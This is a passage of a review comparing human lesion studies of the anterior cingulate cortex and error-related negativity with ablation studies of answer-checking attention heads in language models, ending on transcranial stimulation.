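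This voltage was 9.62 microvolts more negative on errors than on correct responses in the healthy men, but only 1.79 microvolts more negative in the men with rostral ACC damage. In the men with damage elsewhere, the difference was 10.6 microvolts. The healthy men also responded faster and made more errors than the men with rostral ACC damage, but more frequent errors should have made their ERN smaller. The two patient groups made errors about equally often, and when Maier and colleagues compared only trials with matched response times, the difference was still 2.59 microvolts in the men with rostral ACC damage and 10.7 microvolts in the men with damage elsewhere.

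Yet the patients knew when they had been wrong. The researchers scored the spoken judgements with A′, a measure that counts both the errors a person catches and the correct responses he wrongly calls errors. Guessing gives a score of 50, and perfect judgement gives 100. The patients and the men with damage elsewhere both scored 97.7, and the healthy men scored 99.0. The error positivity (Pe), the later wave linked to awareness, was also similar in size in all three groups. Because all three groups scored near the maximum, the task may have been too easy to reveal a mild deficit.

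The patients did not show the usual gain in accuracy after an error. The error rate of the two control groups was about 3.6 percentage points lower after errors than after correct responses, whereas the patients' was 1.8 points higher. The patients still slowed down after errors about as much as the control groups did, with an average slowing of 39 milliseconds across all three groups. The accuracy finding is less secure than the one about awareness, because it rests on six patients and the comparison with the other patient group only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049). The seventh patient had corrected every error and was left out because corrections distort the measure.

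Maier and colleagues conclude that the early signal is not necessary for awareness but probably helps cause the gain in accuracy. The first conclusion follows fairly directly, but the second is much weaker because damage this extensive could have disrupted the signal and the later adjustment separately.

### The patients lost the contrast, not the signal

The separate averages, in microvolts, show whether the response to errors or the response to correct trials had changed.

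| Group | Errors | Correct responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostral ACC damage | −3.67 | −1.89 | −1.79 |
| Healthy | −4.39 | +5.23 | −9.62 |
| Damage elsewhere | −6.14 | +4.43 | −10.6 |

The voltage on errors did not differ significantly between the patients and the healthy men. On correct trials, however, the patients' voltage was about 7 microvolts more negative than the healthy men's, which made it much closer to the usual response to an error.

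With seven men per group, the change on correct trials is much more certain than the lack of change on errors. The published averages and standard errors give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 11 microvolts for the change on correct trials. For errors, the interval runs from 3.3 microvolts larger than the healthy men's response to 4.7 microvolts smaller. The healthy response was only 4.4 microvolts, so the data are also consistent with a large reduction on errors.

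An electrode sums all the waves at a given moment, so a missing positive wave looks the same as an extra negative one. If a positive wave was missing, it was most likely the P300, which peaked around 500 milliseconds after the arrows appeared, close to the time of the key press. But the P300 did not differ significantly between the groups, and a smaller P300 should also have lowered the voltage on errors.

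Maier and colleagues suggest that the dorsal ACC generates a negative wave after every response by default, and that input from other regions normally suppresses it when the response was correct. The rostral ACC might supply information about how much an error matters emotionally. Without that input, the dorsal ACC still produces the wave, but the wave no longer differs between errors and correct responses.

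They modelled this idea on an earlier proposal about the lateral prefrontal cortex. In *Prefrontal-cingulate interactions in action monitoring* (Gehring and Knight, 2000), patients with lateral prefrontal damage also had a negative wave after errors that was similar to the one after correct responses. Gehring and Knight proposed that the lateral prefrontal cortex supplies the rule for which response goes with which stimulus. Without that rule, an intact generator in the ACC would be unable to tell a correct press from an incorrect one, so a region can be essential for the error signal without producing it.

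Despite the change in the negative wave on correct trials, the patients did not call many of their correct responses wrong. This suggests that the wave itself does not make people feel that they have erred. Maier and colleagues think that awareness comes from comparing the response already made with the one that the brain favours after processing the arrows for longer. This comparison would also produce spontaneous corrections, which the patients made as often as the controls.

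Researchers who had looked only at error trials would have found a roughly normal ERN and concluded that the rostral ACC was irrelevant. If they had looked only at the difference between error and correct trials, they might have concluded that the rostral ACC generates the ERN. The same problem can occur in a language model. Suppose a probe's average score is 0.8 on wrong answers and 0.2 on right ones, and an ablation raises the average on right answers to 0.8. The average on wrong answers has not changed, but it no longer distinguishes them from right answers.

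### Corrections without an ERN

Some lesions reduce the difference between error and correct trials by changing the response to errors. Ullsperger and von Cramon (2006), in *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing*, tested nine patients with one-sided damage to the basal ganglia and seven with one-sided damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex. In both groups, the ERN on errors was greatly reduced, while the wave on correct trials was about normal.

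Participants were asked to correct every error they noticed. The basal ganglia patients corrected 82 per cent of their errors and their healthy controls 75 per cent, at about the same speed. These patients had no detectable Pe either, so neither of the two standard error waves seems to be necessary for correction. Of the lateral prefrontal patients, four corrected about 90 per cent of their errors and three only about 20 per cent. In those three, the damage extended into the underlying white matter that connects the region to the ACC and the basal ganglia. But the scalp signals of the two groups looked much alike, so a missing ERN did not predict who could correct errors.

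Ullsperger and von Cramon point out that the ACC may have been active even if the wave is missing from the average. If the signal comes 30 milliseconds after the press on one trial and 110 on the next, the peaks don't line up, and the average can be almost flat even when every trial contains a full-sized wave. The basal ganglia patients' response times were unusually variable, which fits this explanation, but only loosely.

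### Damage to the dorsal ACC itself

Cases of dorsal ACC damage conflict more than any others, even though they should show the clearest effects, since the dorsal ACC is the most commonly proposed source of the ERN. In 2002, Swick and Turken described a patient with a small dorsal ACC lesion and a reduced ERN. According to Modirrousta and Fellows, this patient corrected slightly fewer errors than normal but still slowed down after them.

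Stemmer, Segalowitz and colleagues (2004) also studied the ERN after medial frontal damage, in *Error detection in patients with lesions to the medial prefrontal cortex*. Maier and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rostral damage severely reduces the ERN, but note that it included no measure of awareness. By contrast, the two patients in *Anterior cingulate cortex and cognitive control* (Løvstad, Funderud and colleagues, 2012) had an entirely normal ERN and normal Stroop performance, despite dorsal ACC damage on one side only. Their lesions did have some electrical effect, because another wave, which novel stimuli evoke, was smaller than usual.

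Behavioural studies have also found surprisingly little impairment. *Is anterior cingulate cortex necessary for cognitive control?* (Fellows and Farah, 2005) reported on patients with ACC damage who did the Stroop task and a go/no-go task, in which people must respond to some stimuli and withhold the response to others. According to *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, the patients adjusted normally when the experimenters varied the amount of conflict. This is evidence against the view that the ACC must detect conflict before the rest of the brain can respond to it.

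Three of those patients also took part in a study that did find a deficit. *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction* (Modirrousta and Fellows, 2008) compared five patients, whose lesions all included the dorsal ACC, with 19 healthy people. Separate versions of the flanker task measured slowing, reporting and correction. The patients corrected 66 per cent of their errors and the controls 68 per cent, but the patients took an average of 709 milliseconds to correct an error, compared with 223 for the controls. All five patients were slow, and the delay remained after allowing for each person's usual response time. The patients were as good as the controls at pressing another key when the frame around the arrows blinked, so a difficulty with making any second key press does not explain the delay.

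Modirrousta and Fellows infer that the dorsal ACC supports a fast route to detecting errors, based on the efference copy, and that the patients relied on a slower one. The timing is consistent with this, because the patients corrected errors about as slowly as they reported them (776 milliseconds). But if fast corrections are only late correct responses, the lesions may have delayed the correct response itself, which would be a fault in producing responses rather than in monitoring them.

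The paper also describes error reporting as spared, but its evidence for this is weak. The patients reported 43 per cent of their errors and the controls 64 per cent. The difference was not significant, but the comparison includes only four patients because one could not do this version of the task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the deficit runs from about −8 to 50 percentage points, which is consistent with either no deficit or a large one. The evidence that awareness survives medial frontal damage comes mainly from Maier and colleagues.

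In a second experiment, participants watched a series of letters and pressed one of two keys, "certain" or "somewhat certain", whenever a letter matched the one two places before. When they pressed for a letter that did not match, healthy people chose "somewhat certain" 70 per cent of the time and patients only 14 per cent. Modirrousta and Fellows take this to mean that the patients could not sense a likely error as they made it. However, only three patients and four controls made enough of these errors to be included in this comparison. The patients also averaged 16.4 such errors against the controls' 0.9, which suggests a problem with memory as well. Someone who clearly but falsely remembers seeing a letter has little reason to doubt their response, even if their error monitoring is intact.

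### Recording from the ACC, then removing part of it

Strokes and aneurysms damage whatever the artery supplies, and researchers usually haven't tested the patient beforehand. *Cingulotomy*, a rare operation, avoids both problems. Surgeons make small lesions in the dorsal ACC on both sides to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that has not responded to other treatment. In *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*, Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012) recorded 59 neurons in six such patients during surgery and tested four of the patients again immediately afterwards. The lesions averaged 3.6 cubic centimetres, less than a tenth the size of those in Maier and colleagues' patients.

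The patients saw three digits, two of them the same, and pressed the button for the value of the odd one out. For "211" the answer is 2, although the 2 is in first place and the 1s also correspond to a button. Neurons that responded to the digits fired more when there was more interference of this kind, and their firing also depended on the previous trial. So did the patients' speed. People tend to respond faster when a trial has the same level of interference as the one before, an effect called *conflict adaptation*. A common score for it is

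$$A = (\mathrm{RT}_{cI} - \mathrm{RT}_{cC}) - (\mathrm{RT}_{iI} - \mathrm{RT}_{iC}),$$

where RT is the average response time, the small letter describes the previous trial and the capital the current one, with C for compatible and I for incompatible. If interference costs 100 milliseconds after a compatible trial and 60 after an incompatible one, $A$ is 40.

The patients showed this effect before surgery but not afterwards. Their average speed and error rate did not change. Sheth and colleagues concluded that the dorsal ACC is necessary for adjusting to recent demands but not for doing the task. This looked like the best evidence yet for a causal role, because the surgeons had removed tissue from the place where the neurons carried the signal.

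Sheth and colleagues attributed the loss of conflict adaptation to surgery, but their study had no comparison group, and conflict adaptation fades with practice. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with a 23-minute documentary about house building in place of the operation. In six OCD patients, the adaptation score fell from 73 milliseconds before the film to 9 after it. In seven students, it fell from 38 to −41. The loss can therefore occur without surgery. The lesions may still have contributed, but only a comparison with patients tested twice without an operation could show this.

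Testing before surgery is still worthwhile because without it, an effect of the surgery can't be distinguished from a problem the patient already had. Ochsner et al. (2001), who tested a single cingulotomy patient before and after the operation, noted that some earlier studies had tested patients only afterwards.

The experiment provides little evidence about error monitoring. It measured adjustment to conflict, and the patients pressed the wrong button on only 1.4 per cent of trials before surgery and 1.3 per cent after it. At that rate, 300 trials produce about four errors, too few to measure an ERN or post-error slowing. According to *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a recent review, cingulotomy also cuts the cingulum bundle, a tract of fibres, and its presumed purpose is to disconnect emotional regions from the frontal cortex. Any change in behaviour might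 therefore originate in a region at the far end of those fibres.

### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that many patients had damage on only one side, and the other side still produced the ERN. Both of Løvstad and colleagues' patients had one-sided damage and a normal ERN, while six of Maier and colleagues' seven patients had damage on both sides and almost no difference between errors and correct responses. Three of Modirrousta and Fellows's five patients still had an undamaged right ACC. But one-sided damage to the basal ganglia or the lateral prefrontal cortex reduced the ERN in Ullsperger and von Cramon's patients. An intact second side may therefore preserve the ERN when the generator is damaged, but apparently not when the damage is to the generator's inputs.

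The exact site of the damage probably also matters. Otherwise, it would be odd that damage to the rostral ACC, away from the ERN's presumed generator, has a larger effect than damage to the dorsal ACC in some patients. One possibility is that the ERN has several sources. In the recordings from epilepsy patients, the error signal appeared in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) before the ACC, so a lesion that spares the pre-SMA may leave much of the ERN intact.

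A larger study gives some support to the idea that the dorsal ACC generates monitoring signals, though of a different kind. Oerlemans and colleagues measured the *reward positivity*, the difference between the brain's responses to good and bad feedback about a choice. Sixty-eight stroke patients chose left or right in a virtual maze, then saw a picture of a fruit that showed whether they had chosen correctly. The reward positivity peaked at 0.05 microvolts in the six patients whose damage reached the rear part of the right ACC, which many papers call dorsal, and at 0.81 microvolts in the other 62. Too few patients had damage to the same area on the left to test its effect. Because the measured responses were to external feedback, the result cannot show whether the same tissue is necessary for detecting errors without it.

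Loss of input to an intact generator explains the results of Maier and colleagues and of Gehring and Knight better than loss of the generator does, because a missing generator should not produce a larger wave on correct trials. It fits Ullsperger and von Cramon's results less well, unless the lost input affected the timing of the wave rather than its size. Loss of input would also explain why lesions in many different places reduce the ERN. If the generator depends on input from several regions, damage to any of them could disturb it.

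Time for recovery could explain why behaviour is often normal when the scalp signal is not. Ullsperger and von Cramon tested their patients at least 18 months after the damage, and suggest that other regions had compensated for it without restoring the signal. Modirrousta and Fellows tested theirs between 6 months and 11 years after the damage. Testing patients in the first days after a stroke is also difficult, because they are often tired or in pain and the damage may still be spreading.

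Finally, some of the disagreement may be due to chance. With seven people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.6 standard deviations. If the true difference is one standard deviation, which is large for psychology, the experiment will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. Several reports of normal performance after ACC damage could easily be such misses. Glascher et al. (2012) mapped the lesions of 344 patients against their scores on a battery of tests, and found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the ACC was associated with poorer cognitive control, including conflict monitoring. This result makes it harder to argue from the small studies that the ACC is dispensable, although the battery did not test whether patients noticed their errors.

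### What a double dissociation would require

Maier and colleagues found a *single dissociation*, in which one kind of damage impaired the early signal and the gain in accuracy but spared awareness. One mechanism could produce this result, so it does not show that awareness depends on a separate one. Suppose there is a single error signal, and that reporting an error requires 10 per cent of its normal strength while becoming more accurate requires 50 per cent. The patients kept about 19 per cent of the normal difference between errors and correct responses. With these invented thresholds, they would report their errors normally but gain no accuracy.

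A *double dissociation* would rule out the explanation that damage only weakens a single signal. It requires a second group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who show the opposite pattern: a normal ERN difference and a normal gain in accuracy, but a failure to notice errors. Weakening a single signal could not produce that pattern, because any signal strong enough to raise accuracy would also be strong enough for patients to report the error.

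Nobody seems to have found such patients. The table combines the results above with the earlier lesion studies that Maier and colleagues review. In several rows, the two findings come from different patients.

| Site of damage | Difference between errors and correct responses | Noticing or correcting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rostral ACC | Nearly lost | Normal |
| Dorsal ACC | Reduced in one patient, normal in two | Corrections slow, reporting not clearly impaired |
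| Basal ganglia | Reduced | Corrections normal |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Reduced | Reporting impaired, corrections often impaired |
| Thalamus | Reduced | Reporting impaired |

Damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex can impair awareness of errors, but it also reduces the ERN. The region therefore doesn't qualify as the second site, where damage would impair awareness but leave the ERN intact. These results fit the idea that the ERN and awareness both depend on information from this region about what the correct response was.

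*Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict* (Boschin, Brkic and colleagues, 2016) compared the two regions directly in six patients, who did a card-sorting task in which two rules conflicted. Dorsolateral prefrontal damage abolished the adjustment after conflict but did not change the immediate effect of conflict on performance. Anterior cingulate damage changed neither, so the study doesn't show what the anterior cingulate contributes.

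A convincing test would give both groups of patients the same task and record the ERN, reports, corrections and later accuracy from every patient. The task would have to be hard enough that healthy people score well below the maximum on reporting their errors. Each group should be significantly worse than the other on the measure where it is impaired, because a significant deficit in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. The experimenters would also need to check that patients who fail to report errors understand the instructions and can report other events, as Modirrousta and Fellows did with the blinking frame.

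Even a clear result would show only that the two functions can fail separately, not that the damaged tissue performs either of them. A lesion can also impair a function by cutting fibres that pass through the damaged area or by depriving an intact region of its input.

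## Removing the components that check answers in language models

Two studies from 2025 used ablation and patching to look for components that check answers in language models. Both found a few attention heads that strongly influence whether a model calls an answer right or wrong. It is less clear that these heads monitor errors, or that they only check answers.

### A check that compares digits

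In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with short solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, the working gives "5 + 8 = 13", and the conclusion is that Jane has 13 apples. To create an error, the researchers replaced 13 with another number from 10 to 19 in either the working or the conclusion. All four models could complete every such sum correctly and would rarely write "5 + 8 = 16" themselves, so the task tests how they check someone else's text.

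The researchers then looked for the *circuit* behind the verdict, meaning a small set of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Patching every connection in turn would take too long, because even the smallest models have 84,715 of them per token position. Instead, they estimated each effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{correct}})\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}.$$

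Here $z$ is the activity passing along a connection when the prompt does or does not contain the error, and $P$ measures how strongly the model favours "invalid" over "valid". They added connections in order of estimated effect until the circuit reproduced 99 to 101 per cent of the full model's preference. For each wording of the problem, between 100 and 900 connections were enough.

Most of these connections lie in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the conclusion. Some of the attention heads there, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, attend from each digit of that number to the matching digit in the working. If the working gives 16 and the conclusion 13, a consistency head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. This check should miss the error when the same wrong number appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

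It does fail. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly, meaning it rejected the solution with the error and accepted the one without it.

| Model | Error in the working only | Same error in both places | Gain from the repair described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 | Large |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 | Large |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 12.3 | Modest |
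| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 41.0 | Large |

Pair scoring does not separate misses from false alarms, but the error-free solutions were of the same kind in both tests, so the drop must come mainly from misses.

To test the heads directly, the researchers ran the models on solutions with the repeated error. They took the attention pattern from a solution whose two numbers disagreed, multiplied it by a little over 3, and patched it into two to six consistency heads. Accuracy rose substantially in all four models. As a control, they patched the same number of other heads, chosen at random.

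This procedure is closer to stimulation than to a lesion. It shows that the heads can trigger the verdict "invalid", but not that the model needs them to reach it. Attention weights normally sum to 1, so the multiplied pattern is stronger than any the head would produce by itself. The procedure patches only solutions that contain an error, so it would not reveal whether the patch also makes a model reject correct solutions. The random control is also fairly weak, because in Qwen-2.5-1.5B the six consistency heads are all in layers 12 and 13, while the six random heads are scattered from layer 1 to layer 27.

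### Why the check does not use the sum

The models can add 5 and 8, but their check does not use the result. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the addition finishing too late in the layers. The circuit that computes the sum lies mostly in the higher layers, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B a probe could read the correct sum only there. An attention head in layer 12 can fetch from earlier positions only what the layers below it have written, so it cannot use a sum that the model completes in layer 22, even if the sum appeared many words ago.

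The researchers tested this by feeding the state of a higher layer back into an early one. All the correct sums begin with 1, so once the model has read the 1 in "16", its higher layers are already predicting the second digit, which should be 3. The researchers added the layer 22 state at the first digit to layer 1 at the second digit, where the text has 6. This gave the early layers information about both the expected digit and the written one. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 per cent, presumably percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the working alone did not fall much. The change gives the model roughly what the oldest account of the ERN requires, an expected response to compare with the actual one.

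The other models support the explanation less consistently. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and probes could partly read the sum in its middle layers, as the explanation predicts. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest. Llama's gain was modest, which Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of their method. Another possible reason is that Llama reads a two-digit number as a single token, so it has no separate second digit to compare.

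They call the separation between computing and checking a "structural dissociation", meaning that the two circuits occupy different layers. To show a dissociation in the sense used in lesion studies, they would have to remove the checking circuit and show that the model still adds correctly, which they did not do.

The circuits may also do little to explain why models miss errors, because the researchers built them only from pairs that the model had judged correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits found by earlier methods. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with its average activity, the circuits matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent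 of those it got wrong. Adding some of the omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its match on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and barely changed its match on correct answers. A circuit can therefore seem complete when tested on correct answers but omit components that cause the model's errors.

### Three heads in the countdown task

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that checks its own attempts at the countdown task, in which a player combines three or four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the task by reinforcement learning, and its written working became very regular. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tried one combination after another, marked each failure "(not 28)", and finally wrote "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. The choice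 between "not" and "this" shows whether the model judged the attempt correct.

Just before the model gave its verdict, a probe distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with over 90 per cent accuracy at almost every layer. The probe's weights give one direction for success and another for failure. In a few published examples, adding the success direction made the model accept a wrong attempt, such as 52 when the target was 46. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often this works.

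To find the components that write these directions, they then selected the 50 MLP neurons in each layer whose output was closest to each direction. Some of the success neurons promote words like "yes" and "correctly", while many of the failure neurons promote Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough". Setting the success neurons in the upper half of the network to zero lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures). "This" was still the most likely word, so these neurons contribute to the verdict but don't determine it.

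Removing attention heads had a larger effect. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number when an attempt succeeded. Lee and colleagues ranked these 33 by how strongly their weights would activate the success neurons, then removed them in that order. The model stopped validating its solutions after they had removed three heads, all in layer 17.

The test used 300 problems that the intact model had solved and validated. The researchers set the heads' output to zero each time the model was about to give a verdict. The model then rejected nearly all of its correct solutions and kept searching indefinitely. The activations of most of the strongest success neurons also fell to near zero or below. As a baseline, the researchers removed five random sets of 3 heads and five of 33.

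Other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of 6 to 17 heads whose removal also stopped validation, so Lee and colleagues say they found a critical component, not the whole circuit. Still, one of the three heads appears in every set, and each of the other two is missing from only one. The larger sets may include heads that make no difference, because the researchers removed heads in ranked order until the model failed.

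### The model rejected correct answers

If we treat the countdown model as an error monitor, the ablation caused false alarms, not misses. Lee and colleagues tested only correct solutions, which the ablated model labeled wrong. It would presumably still have labeled wrong attempts wrong. A researcher who counted only detected errors would then have found no deficit, even though the model's labels no longer distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. In Maier and colleagues' patients, the brain signal also no longer distinguished correct responses from errors.

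The heads attend to the target number, so they may only carry it to where another component compares it with the result. Without a target, no attempt would match, and the model would default to "not", which is the right verdict for most attempts. Activation patching could test whether the heads carry the target or the verdict. Suppose the model has reached 28 with a target of 28, and we replace the heads' output with their output from a run where the model reached a target of 35. The model should then reject 28 if the heads carry the target, but still accept it if they carry the verdict.

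The method of removal could also have produced the bias towards "not". *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing a head removes both its average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the heads' average output favours "this", zeroing them would shift the model's criterion even if they contributed nothing to its sensitivity. Repeating the test with mean ablation, on wrong attempts as well as right ones, would help to show whether zeroing caused the bias.

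The model could still do the arithmetic, largely because the experiment disabled the heads only when the model judged a result that was already in the text. Disabling them throughout would show whether the model also needs them to find solutions. Because the model never accepted a solution, it could not give a final answer, so measuring ordinary accuracy would have made the lesion look like a loss of arithmetic.

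General damage to a model can also look like the loss of a specific function. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes models that kept writing plausible reasoning after selected heads were ablated but never reached the phrase "The answer is". Other models confused the question with the worked examples in the prompt. Automatic scoring would count all of these outputs as wrong answers, so experimenters need to read what the damaged model writes.

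### Larger and newer models

Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on two other models, giving each five worked examples of the task. In Qwen2.5-3B before their training, removing all the heads that attended to the target still disrupted nearly every verdict, but removing the three heads did so less often. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

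Disrupting self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, required turning off far more heads. The smaller of the two effective sets contained 351 of the model's 1,920 heads. Even then, the model usually rejected a correct solution but then corrected itself, with a remark such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues see this as a hint of a larger circuit. But if the heads were off only at the verdict, as in the first experiment, they were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", and the model may have recovered only because the ablation had ended.

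Nobody seems to have replicated *The Validation Gap* directly, and compute requirements limit such work on the largest models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) used ablation and patching to study sign errors in five models, but left out the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large because the interventions would have taken too much computation.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a version of countdown. The model must write "BACK" when it abandons a line of search, so they could label every step by whether the target was still reachable. By the end of the working, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But none of the directions they found consistently improved the model's reasoning, even one they optimised to make correct answers more likely.

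This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who changed the model's verdict on an attempt but not its quality. Two other papers differ in the same way. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that hidden states predict reasoning errors across model families and sizes, but that four kinds of intervention failed to use this information to improve reasoning. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an intervention in which an internal confidence signal restored error detection after the researchers had corrupted information about the answer. A monitor's signal may be able to change what a model reports about its answer without helping the performer produce a better one.

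Newer models may also be able to get around the gap that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that conventional models are poor at locating mistakes in written reasoning, while reasoning models show signs of identifying their own errors. One plausible explanation is that a reasoning model can write out 5 + 8 = 13 again before it gives a verdict, which makes the sum available to the lowest layers as tokens. This has the same effect as the repair but requires no intervention inside the network. The failures of small models from 2024 on single-word verdicts are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can check.

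### A chip with no part for each game

Neither 2025 study tested whether its heads matter for anything besides checking. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed why such a test is necessary by applying the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes that system as a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, and Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

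Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Some removals stopped only one of the three games. None of the transistors was designed for a particular game, because the chip went on sale years before any of the games existed. Each transistor does a small general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game fails if it depends on that job at a critical moment. In a brain, the same pattern of failures would look like evidence of a region specialised for one game, such as Donkey Kong.

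Similarly, a head that fetches numbers from earlier in the text could look like a checking head because the countdown verdict depends on that general operation. Testing two or three other tasks may not reveal this, since the chip's transistors looked specific even when the researchers compared three games. Knowing what operation the head performs also helps.

### Circuits that matter for every task

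In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often circuits in language models are specific to their task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of the examples.

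They measured *consistency* as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the harm from removing a task's own circuit with the harm from removing the others. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the *specificity gap* is

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

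Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and that removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The "addition circuit" is then hardly more important for addition than the average of the other circuits.

Li and Subramani did this for parts of two sizes and estimated the effects in two ways. Each cell of the table gives both estimates.

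| Parts of the circuit | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of single neurons are much more specific than circuits of whole components, which are barely specific, but only the whole-component circuits recur from one example to the next. Zeroing the parts and setting them to their averages led to the same conclusions.

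The component circuits had passed the usual control. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. For those tasks, the harm therefore didn't depend only on how much was removed, but the circuit could still be equally important for every task, which is what Li and Subramani found. Lee and colleagues' comparison with random heads has the same limitation. A stricter comparison would use sets of three drawn from the other 30 heads that attend to the target.

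Experiments that remove components still need to remove random ones as a control. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing attention heads thought to have a role in logic hurt the Qwen3 models more than removing random heads did, but a Mistral model got much worse in both cases. Without the random control, the Mistral result would have looked like strong evidence that the heads had those roles.

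The low specificity of component circuits does not directly apply to the checking heads, because much of it comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and only three were attention heads, which seemed to have general roles. Addition was also an exception to the low specificity. Removing the components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. Since both checking studies used arithmetic, the checking heads could be more specific than Li and Subramani's averages suggest.

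The results cast more doubt on the claim that one circuit detects both kinds of arithmetic error. Bertolazzi and colleagues base this claim partly on the overlap between the circuits for each kind, since 92 per cent of the connections in Qwen-2.5-1.5B's smaller circuit also belong to the larger one. Of all the connections in either circuit, the two share 20 per cent in that model and up to 80 per cent in the others. Using a closely related method, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56 per cent of their components. The measures are not strictly comparable, because one counts connections and the other counts components, but substantial overlap is evidently common even between largely unrelated tasks.

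Testing the heads on another task is more direct. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads that support logical reasoning and then tested the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, removing the heads for one part of the reasoning did about as little harm as removing random heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B it did more harm than removing random heads. The same kind of head may be fairly specialised in one model and not in another. For the consistency heads, a good second task would require the model to match two numbers without judging whether anything is wrong, for example by saying which of two people has the same number of apples as Jane. If removing the heads impaired this as much as it impaired error detection, they would be better described as matching heads than as monitors.

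## Magnetic, electrical and ultrasound stimulation through the human skull

A researcher can disable an attention head for one run of a language model and restore it for the next. Brain damage can't be reversed between trials, and researchers test most patients months or years after it occurs, when other regions may have taken over the damaged region's functions. The nearest equivalent in healthy people is stimulation through the skull. The same person can do the same task with and without stimulation, and has little time to adapt. But the experimenter cannot see exactly which neurons have changed, and the effects on error monitoring have mostly been small.

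### How each method reaches the brain

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the scalp. A current pulse in the coil peaks within about 200 microseconds and ends within about a millisecond. The pulse's magnetic field induces a current in the cortex underneath, which usually disrupts the normal pattern of activity there. *Combining TMS and EEG to study cognitive function and cortico–cortico interactions* (Taylor, Walsh and Eimer, 2008) reports that moving the coil by less than a centimetre can abolish the hand twitch that a pulse over the motor cortex produces.

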